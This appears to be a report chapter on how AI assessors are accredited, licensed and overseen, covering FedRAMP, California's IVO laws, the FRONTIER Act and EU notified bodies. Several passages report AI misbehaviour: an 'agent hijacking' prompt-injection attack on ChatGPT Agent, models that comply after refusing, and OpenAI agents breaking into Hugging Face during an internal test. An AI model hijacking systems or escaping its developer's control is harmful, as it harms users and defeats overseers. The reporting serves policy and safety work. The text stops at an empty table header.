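One accreditation doesn't always seem to be enough. The British certification firm BSI has accreditations from Dutch, British and American bodies for the same AI standard, a combination that BSI (2026) advertised as a world first. Presumably some customers prefer an accreditor they know. Mutual recognition also has gaps, because NVLAP can create special programmes for functions that belong to government, and some of these fall outside the international arrangements. Classified tests of whether a model could help build a weapon would be a likely candidate for such a programme.

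### Two schemes for security testers

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews cloud services for American government agencies, has relied on approved private assessors for many years. Its founding memorandum of 2011 called for a programme of consistent, independent assessments, according to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*. Cloud companies hire and pay the assessors, so taxpayers don't pay for the first assessment.

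A firm that wants to become a FedRAMP assessor first needs accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a private body, under the standard for inspection bodies. A2LA requires the firm to spend at least a year in its general cyber security programme before it will consider the firm for FedRAMP work. FedRAMP then decides for itself whether to approve the firm. To stay approved, an assessor must pass a review every year and a full on-site reassessment every two years.

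A2LA also sets rules on assessors' staff and ownership. According to ExecutiveGov's *A2LA updates requirements for FedRAMP recognized 3rd party assessors*, its revised policy accepts a wider range of certificates from penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses. Assessor firms must also declare any foreign ownership, control or influence. An AI scheme would need a similar rule if its assessors handled unreleased models.

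FedRAMP (2026) refuses attestations from assessors it has not recognised, so an assessor that loses recognition also loses its FedRAMP work. An assessor whose recognition is revoked twice can never regain it. NVLAP's general procedure, by contrast, sets no limit on new applications.

Despite these checks, some assessors' work has been poor. At a strategy session in the 2024 financial year, more than ten years after the scheme began, FedRAMP complained that assessors kept delivering reports below its standards for documentation and accurate testing. The proposed changes included new requirements for each role, more focused training, and exercises at a cyber range in Baltimore, where assessors would have to show their skills on a practice network.

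The complaint shows that serious problems can persist despite accreditation and regular reassessment, though not how many reports were bad or whether the assessors' dependence on their clients was to blame. FedRAMP knew about these problems because it received the reports. A government that approved AI assessors but never read their work would be much less likely to notice them.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a comparable scheme, CHECK, for firms that carry out penetration tests on government systems and critical infrastructure. The centre approves the firms itself, whereas FedRAMP leaves much of the judgement about competence to A2LA. CHECK also puts more weight on individuals, requiring each approved firm to have a qualified team leader who has passed a demanding practical examination and holds a security clearance. The examiners build the target system, so they know which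 weaknesses a candidate should find. Examinations for AI assessors could likewise use systems with planted faults.

### Who accredits AI assessors now

Nearly all current accreditation in AI concerns management systems. UKAS ran a pilot for firms that wanted to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. By September 2025, seven firms in the first group were close to finishing and another 12 had applications in progress. UKAS was observing their audits in Britain, the US, China and India. BSI was the first to gain accreditation, that November, and ISOQAR, another British certification firm, had gained it by March 2026, as reported in Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026).

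Accreditors have also started to accredit organisations that certify individuals for AI work. On 18 August 2026, UKAS accredited PECB, a certification company, to certify people who audit AI management systems or help companies set them up. PECB (2026) calls this the first UKAS accreditation of its kind.

Under these schemes, UKAS accredits BSI, BSI certifies that a company manages AI in an orderly way, and a buyer hopes that the company's models are therefore safer. Good management probably helps, but the schemes don't require anyone to test whether a model can assist with a cyberattack or whether its safeguards work, so a developer could hold a valid certificate and still release a model that is easy to jailbreak.

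Some criteria and institutions for accrediting auditors of management systems already exist, so Kalkar and colleagues go too far when they write that there are none yet to accredit or certify AI evaluators. Their claim is much closer to the truth for people who test models, although Singapore's new programme for testing firms is an attempt to fill the gap, and some American states have begun to write approval schemes into law.

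Other proposals cover private auditors of frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several tiers and extra endorsements for specialist subjects. They would add a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, under standards that the government approves. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise approve assessors only for defined categories of work. If no organisation had all the necessary skills, several could form a consortium, with one of them accountable for the result.

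Their surveillance plan adds reviews of finished work to periodic visits. The oversight body would examine some evaluations chosen at random, some with serious consequences and some that had prompted credible complaints. It would then accept the work, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. An assessor whose evidence did not support its conclusions would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. FedRAMP's trouble with poor reports is a good reason to check finished work, though the body would need staff who could spot a bad evaluation.

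### Firms or people?

A government with few standards could start by certifying individual practitioners. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government compared this with certifying assessors' procedures and accrediting whole firms, and chose to begin with individuals. More than 524 companies provide AI assurance, which ranges from bias audits to technical tests, and they contributed about £1 billion to the British economy in 2024.

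Buyers in this market had little basis for judging quality. Some people already held certificates in AI assurance, but no UKAS-accredited organisation had issued any of them. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm.

The main reason to start with people is that the market can't yet supply what the alternatives need. An accreditor needs standards to assess a firm against, and the available ones are few and narrow. Certifying a procedure, such as a method for bias audits, could make services more consistent, but it could also imply a consensus that doesn't exist and make the method harder to change. Certification is also slow and expensive. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, it takes an average of six months to a year, and many firms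 have decided against it because of the cost.

Certifying practitioners depends on good training and a clear list of the skills an auditor needs. Existing courses in AI governance, cyber security and internal auditing may teach some of those skills, but it is still unclear which combination the work requires. Firms told the government that they trained auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use. According to the roadmap, a regulated profession would be premature.

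In June 2026 the British government announced a consortium to build an AI assurance profession. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it, and its members include UKAS and BSI. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium's first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics, a registration process, a skills framework and guidance on the information that assessors need from clients. AI auditing is likely to be the first specialism with its own certificate. PECB already has accredited certificates for one part of the field, so employers may adopt those before the official scheme is ready.

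An individual certificate shows that an auditor has specific knowledge, but not whether the auditor's employer depends on one developer for most of its income, lets managers soften reports or stores an unreleased model on a badly protected server. Accreditation of firms can cover all of these, but a firm's best people can leave soon after the accreditor's visit. Established schemes therefore often combine the two, as NVLAP does with its approved signatories and CHECK with its team leaders.

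Certifying individual auditors first is reasonable for the broad British market, because an accreditor would struggle to write one set of requirements for hundreds of firms that offer such different services. It isn't enough for the few assessors that test unreleased frontier models, because a mistake there could leak a dangerous model, and certifying an auditor doesn't secure the building where the testing happens.

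An accreditor can check these firms' security, ownership, record-keeping and conflicts of interest before test methods are settled. Kalkar and colleagues propose much the same order for approving assessors, starting with expertise and quality management, which an outsider can verify today, and requiring validated test methods once they exist. Until then, the scope on the certificate would have to state that nobody has yet checked whether the firm's tests measure what they are supposed to.

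## Laws that license, designate or register AI assessors

An accreditation body can find that a firm is competent, but it takes a law to make anyone hire the firm or act on its findings. Several American states passed such laws in 2026, members of Congress have drafted two more, and the EU has extended an older system to AI.

The laws approve assessors in different ways. Registration puts a firm on a public list once it has supplied some information. Designation means that officials have judged the firm suitable. Licensing goes further, because nobody without a licence may do the work. Here are the main schemes:

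| Scheme | Who approves | What the assessor must show | Must anyone hire one? | Effect of a finding | How approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | State agency, by designation | Expertise, methods, independence | No | A court can take the audit into account | Suspension or termination, under rules still to come |
| California AB 1405 (law) | Same agency, by registration | Business details, standards used, any accreditations | No | None specified | Removal, after a chance to fix the fault |
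| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Nobody | Nothing in advance | Yes, large developers, every year from 2028 | Officials can read the report; the public gets a summary | No approval to lose |
| EU AI Act (law) | National authorities | Competence, independence, insurance, security | Yes, for some high-risk systems | The maker needs the certificate to sell | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | New official in the US Commerce Department | A plan, qualified staff, independence from the AI industry | Yes, very large developers | Officials can follow up, but release is not blocked automatically | Compulsory revocation on listed grounds |

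### California's two lists

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both Californian laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary status for assessors, called "independent verification organisation" (IVO). Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant tells the state's Government Operations Agency about its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its pay can't depend on the result.

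California's law doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO or reserve any work for IVOs. A developer's main incentive to use one is that, in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The law firm's commentary on Mondaq predicts that this will give developers some protection, but says the meaning is unclear. An audit could also hurt a developer, since a plaintiff might use it to show that the developer ignored a warning.

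According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first version of the bill let the state's attorney general designate private certifiers for three years at a time. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Legislators removed the presumption, which makes the law safer by reducing the incentive to seek lenient certifiers, but also reduces demand for IVOs' services.

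They also dropped a plan for a seven-member commission that would have written safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. The agency will instead consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must consider existing standards when setting its criteria, but SB 813 doesn't require it to write a test that every IVO must use. Two IVOs could therefore examine the same model by quite different methods.

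Under the second law, AB 1405, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering. The law defines this as an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A laboratory that only measures whether a model can break into a network would probably not have to register.

Getting on the register requires little proof of competence. A firm lists any accreditations it has and describes its services in up to 500 words. It also supplies a procedure that names the standards it uses and explains any claims it makes about accuracy. The agency gives the firm a number, which it must display in its advertising. The state will publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but customers who see an official number in an advertisement may well think the state endorses the firm.

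The rules for registered auditors are stricter. A firm can't audit a system that it helped to design, and it can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the client for what is being audited. Individual auditors can't discuss future employment with the client while working on the audit. An earlier version of the law also barred them from joining the client for a year afterwards, but the final version lets them seek a job there as soon as the audit ends.

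The audit report must describe its limitations, including any evidence or systems the auditor could not see. But the report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Anthropic proposed a more open arrangement in June 2026, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that bill for legislators. Evaluators would publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report and be largely free to criticise the developer's conduct.

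Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and an audit firm can't punish an employee who does so. The agency can investigate, remove the firm from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules count as meeting AB 1405's requirements on independence and reporting, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicate rules, but the board will need help to judge whether an accountant has misread an AI evaluation.

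State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued on 18 September, moved the agency's deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and its deadline for the register from January 2029 to 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029, so registration will be voluntary for 13 months.

California has regulated AI auditors, but by July 2026 it had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. Legislators had removed proposed requirements from several bills. Trade groups opposing one bill complained that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could audit and how, which the two new laws partly address.

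The executive order also asked for advice on stronger measures, such as making large developers host IVOs in their laboratories. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November. It proposes that licensed IVOs assess the largest developers continuously and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state would set the baseline standards. The legislature would have to pass new laws to carry out these recommendations.

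The panel of experts behind the report also suggested that the state consider assigning assessors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies would keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports both the remark and the proposal. SB 813's ban on paying for a particular result doesn't address this pressure, because a developer can pay in full for a critical audit and hire a different auditor the next year.

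### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois instead required audits without approving the auditors. SB 315 applies to large-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. The auditor must list the people involved, describe the methods and any conflicts of interest, and report significant departures from the requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

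According to the committee's summary, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase refers to a detailed body of rules. AI auditing has no comparable rules yet, so the developer effectively decides who is competent when it hires an auditor. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the reports and may notice a bad one, but they have no register from which to remove the auditor.

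Connecticut has chosen a pilot scheme for up to five assessors. With so few, officials can read every report, and FedRAMP's trouble with its cloud assessors suggests that they should. The cap also limits the damage if the criteria turn out to be wrong. But the approved firms face little competition, and a pilot with five firms may not reveal the problems that would arise with fifty.

### An approval without a statute

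In February 2025, before any of these laws existed, the federal US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) chose the data company Scale AI as its first authorised third-party evaluator. Developers could ask Scale to test their models and could choose whether to share the results with the institute. The arrangement was voluntary and needed no new statute, so the institute could use Scale's staff and equipment straight away.

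No statute set out how a rival could apply, what would count as a conflict of interest or how Scale could lose its position. These gaps soon mattered. In June 2025 Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive. Scale had also been selling training data to several of the developers whose models it might test. This does not prove that its tests were biased, and Scale later worked with the institute on the DualChem chemistry benchmark. But a public scheme should have a rule for what happens when a developer buys a large stake in an approved assessor.

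### The federal proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would have put CAISI in charge of licensing IVOs. Every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to hire a licensed IVO to check both whether it obeyed the law and whether its precautions were good enough. The IVO would have reported twice a year.

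The sponsors separated these two jobs in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They also gave the licensing power to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, whose fees from developers would cover only the cost of registering them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, with revenue and spending counted over the previous 36 months:

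| Tier | Who belongs to it | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None required |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

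The under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

#### Compliance and adequacy

Every large developer would have to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. A yearly audit would check whether the developer follows that framework. Any competent third party could do the audit without a licence, as long as neither side has a financial interest in the other.

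The bill would have officials set minimum requirements for frameworks, but a developer could meet these and still set a limit that is too high. For example, a developer might promise to delay any model that scores above 90% on a test about biological weapons, then release one that scores 85%. An auditor would find that the developer had kept its promise, even if a model scoring 60% could already help somebody cause a disaster.

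A licensed IVO has to judge whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also fit one of the bill's categories, such as help with a weapon that isn't publicly available or a model escaping its developer's control.

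This is much harder to judge than compliance. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster costing $100 billion, the expected annual loss is $10 million, which is small beside the revenue of a very large developer. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $1 billion. Evaluations can show what a model can do, but nobody can yet measure the probability of a disaster precisely enough to choose between those figures, so two honest IVOs could look at the same test results and disagree completely.

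The licensing condition has a similar problem. The under secretary must find that every part of an applicant's plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the applicant assesses reach an acceptable level of risk. No applicant could meet this condition if it were read literally, because an assessor can find faults but doesn't control whether the developer fixes them. Officials would presumably read it more loosely, but a court might read it literally.

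#### What happens after a finding

An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the under secretary and the developer on the same day. This would give the developer less opportunity to have a finding softened before officials see it. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it will do, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that is enough. Developers would also have to publish a redacted version of each report.

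If an IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary would decide whether to restrict the model. A bad report would not stop a release by itself. Developers that refuse access or ignore their reporting duties could be fined up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

The two versions differ on when an IVO loses its licence. The June draft required revocation if models that the IVO had verified turned out to be too risky, even if the IVO had given a warning. That would have punished an assessor for a developer's refusal to act. Under the July bill, an IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to carry it out. Both versions also require revocation when new technology makes an IVO's methods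 obsolete. This rule is sensible in a field where tests become outdated so quickly, provided that officials notice obsolete methods in time.

#### Where the bills stand

Neither proposal is law. The June text was a discussion draft. The FRONTIER Act, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, went to two House committees on 23 July and had not advanced by September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where the text could change as much as it did between June and July.

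### Fifty lists of approved assessors

Software companies object that state schemes will fragment the market. An assessor might have to register in California, join a pilot in Connecticut and follow a different reporting format in Illinois to examine the same model. Large audit firms can handle the paperwork more easily than small technical laboratories, which may have better testers. Developers could also pay several times for nearly identical audits.

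States can reduce this cost without giving up their schemes. SB 813 directs California's agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards and, where practicable, to accept reports that a company obtained under similar rules elsewhere. States could also recognise one another's approvals, as accreditation bodies already do. The three state schemes also overlap less than they might appear to, because Illinois requires audits while California regulates auditors.

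The industry would generally prefer one federal law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. California's register might remain in force because it places duties on auditors, not developers, though a court would probably have to decide. The federal alternative doesn't exist yet, so removing the state laws now would leave developers with no audit duty.

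### Notified bodies and the PIP case

The EU has decades of experience with private assessors whose decisions have legal force. Under its AI Act, each member state names an authority that examines applicants and notifies the Commission of those it accepts, which are therefore called notified bodies. An applicant has to show technical competence, independence from the companies it assesses, liability insurance and suitable security. Most applicants are expected to present an accreditation certificate, but they can submit other evidence. Once notified, the Commission and other member states have two weeks to object if the applicant presented a certificate and two months if it didn't.

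Notified bodies have more power than Californian IVOs, because a company that needs their certificate can't legally sell its product without it. But not every maker of a high-risk system needs one. Makers of systems for screening job applicants, for instance, assess themselves. Outside assessment is mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already require it, such as many medical devices. A maker of biometric systems can avoid it by following official European standards, so delays in writing those standards could send more work to notified bodies. Notified bodies don't approve frontier models themselves, which are the AI Office's responsibility.

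The best-known failure of this system involved breast implants. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was PIP's notified body and had approved its quality system. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP's founder later admitted that employees had hidden the evidence from inspectors.

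The French medicines regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants.

An AI assessor can also follow its procedure and still miss what the company is selling. A developer could show the assessor a model with strong safeguards, then give customers a version with weaker ones. An assessor that only reads documents on agreed dates would not find out. Assessors should be able to test the public version without warning and compare the results with those from the version they assessed.

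Defenders of notified bodies can reply that PIP set out to deceive its inspectors, and that the EU has since corrected the main weakness. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, and governments now examine notified bodies more closely. The AI Act also lets notified bodies run their own tests when a company's evidence is insufficient. But too few notified bodies qualified quickly enough under the stricter medical device rules, so in 2023 the EU had to give manufacturers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates.

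Courts also disagreed about what TÜV owed the victims. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim that year, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

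The FRONTIER Act would make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The victim would have to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard in American law. Ordinary carelessness, such as never testing the model, would not be enough to remove the immunity.

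Some protection from liability may be reasonable. One disaster could cost far more than any assessor is worth, and insurers might refuse to cover the risk, so firms might not apply for licences. But full immunity for negligence removes much of an IVO's financial reason to be careful. Congress could instead cap the damages and require insurance up to the cap. Otherwise, the main penalty for a careless IVO would be the loss of its licence, which depends on the under secretary discovering the carelessness.

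## How test results feed safety rules and the chain of assurance

The value of a test depends partly on where the results go. Officials have to see an assessor's reports to catch careless work, and a hospital can't avoid a dangerous model unless somebody warns it. In a complete assurance chain, results pass from the developer's own testers through its internal auditors, an outside assessor and a national body to somebody who has to make a decision, such as a regulator, a buyer, an insurer or a court.

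### What each link passes on

| Link | What it passes on | What it tends to hold back | What the next link could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's testers | Scores and a description of the safeguards | Full transcripts, abandoned tests | Tests that staff skipped or ran against company policy |
| Internal audit | Findings on whether staff followed the policy | Most of its report, from anyone outside | A policy that staff followed but that is too weak |
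| Outside assessor | A report to the developer, often a shorter public one | Trade secrets and some of the evidence | Dangers that only secret knowledge reveals |
| National body | Findings to the developer and the government | Dangerous tasks, classified details | A breach of the law, or a fault that appears only in the buyer's own setting |

Few results travel the whole way. AISI and CAISI get unreleased models straight from developers, and many buyers see only what the developer publishes.

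Most testing still happens inside the companies, where staff can fix a fault while they are training the model. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 criticising two common methods, single-prompt tests and refusal rates. A model may refuse a harmful request at first but comply later in the conversation. If company policy asks only for single-prompt tests, an internal auditor will find that staff followed the policy, and somebody from outside has to object to the policy itself.

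Outside assessors sometimes make what Brundage and colleagues call "abstraction errors", in which a correct finding about one part of a company gives a false picture of the whole. An assessor might test the best-known product while a riskier version runs inside the company, or the developer might loosen a filter after the test. Two parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A developer can also defend its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed, a problem that a national body with access to intelligence is well placed to catch.

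Each reader needs a different amount of detail. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and to the body that oversees assessors. A regulator or court would also receive it if the company had to correct something. A buyer or insurer would learn how the model performs in the use that concerns them, without seeing the developer's trade secrets. The public would get a short statement of what the assessor examined, what it concluded and what it could not check. Kalkar and colleagues would also let an assessor return a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a company gains nothing by withholding records.

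Buyers can struggle to check systems themselves. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its own algorithm. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency did not supply all of it on time, which delayed later audits.

Information can also travel back along the chain. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that builds products on somebody else's model can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. Courts get involved last, usually after harm has happened, but they can order a company to hand over records it would never have shown an assessor. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged that the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

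A favourable finding can also help a company in court. Connecticut's pilot scheme lets companies that pass verification use that result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. The limits of the finding then matter, because a judge may not know that the assessor tested an earlier version of the model.

### Advice, evidence or a condition of release

A government can treat a test result as advice to the developer, as evidence for a regulator or as a condition of release. Advice requires the least certainty, because even one working attack gives the developer a good reason to fix the weakness, however few attacks the tester tried. A regulator has to connect the result to a legal duty and defend it against the developer's lawyers. A condition of release needs a pass mark and a rule for inconclusive scores, such as 12 out of 40. A mistaken decision would delay a harmless model or allow the release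 of a dangerous one.

The best-documented successes are cases in which a testing body advised a developer. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on its user's behalf, and found two security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with "agent hijacking", which means planting instructions where the agent will read them, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

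OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so the fix protected people already using it.

AISI found the flaws in GPT-5's biological safeguards during a longer collaboration with OpenAI that also covered ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave the institute access to prototypes, to versions with some protections removed, and to the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The two sides met weekly. OpenAI responded to AISI's reports with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies and, in some cases, retraining.

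These accounts come from OpenAI, which had an interest in describing the partnership favorably. Still, the fixes were specific, and the ChatGPT Agent attack makes it hard to dismiss the testing as a formality. The accounts are much weaker evidence that government testing can delay a release. When OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns in late September 2026, as AP reported, the company made that decision itself.

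### After a bad result

#### The UK

If OpenAI had ignored AISI's reports, AISI could have told ministers or published a warning, though a warning might have jeopardised its access to the next model. It could not have stopped the launch. Voluntary testing works well when the developer agrees there is a problem and can fix it easily, but it is least useful when the fix would delay the launch by months.

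#### The EU

The AI Office can first demand information from a model's developer. If the answers aren't enough to tell whether the developer is obeying the law, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists (ai-act-law.eu). The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can ask for access to the model, including its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*).

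If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk, the Commission can ask the developer to take measures to reduce it. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission makes either request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*.

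The office took the first of these steps in August 2026, within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the office asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

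It is uncertain how readily the office will go further. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Campaigners wanted faster action, and Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The office's formal powers are strong, but every step takes time, and developers can release a model without waiting for its approval.

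#### The FRONTIER Act

The American bill would allow a much faster response. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. The power to suspend internal use is important because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so withdrawing a product from the market would not have stopped them.

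Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The secretary could skip that step and issue the order without warning if the danger was too imminent. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have another 30 days to hold it and decide. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, so if both sides used all their time, the secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. The final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

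An order would also cover modified copies of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, unless the secretary decided otherwise. Without this rule, a developer could retrain the model slightly and release it under another name.

Test results would matter most at the final stage. If the secretary had published methods for judging such a risk, officials would have to apply them and attach the assessment to the order. Otherwise, a written statement of the facts and reasons would be enough. This would give a secretary who wants more discretion a reason not to publish methods. The secretary would also have to consult the under secretary for AI security, who oversees the assessors, but could ignore the advice.

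The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but would have to obey it during the challenge unless the court suspended it. Fines could reach $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders but leave the whole decision to one politician.

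The secretary would have to publish final orders and explain any redactions. But the government's copies of assessors' reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public would depend on the redacted versions that developers publish.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to also include rules on containing models because of the Hugging Face incident, according to Kelley (2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

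### The White House accord

American developers have meanwhile promised to build part of the chain themselves. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Infosecurity Magazine lists four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
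2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text leaves open whether the steps will later become law. AP noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing.

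The original text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to hold a board committee meeting by then.

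The order of these dates is awkward because the auditors could start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, and a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

A larger weakness is that the four layers end at the board, and none sends its findings to a regulator or the public. A board can replace a chief executive who ignores an audit, but directors also answer to shareholders who may want the model released. A national body could receive the auditors' reports and compare the six companies, which no single board can do.

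### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord by promising to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These "embedded" evaluators could watch the training, read internal records and ask engineers to explain their decisions, while an outsider who tests a finished model sees only its answers.

Anthropic proposed giving embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and in September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will fund the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators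 should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
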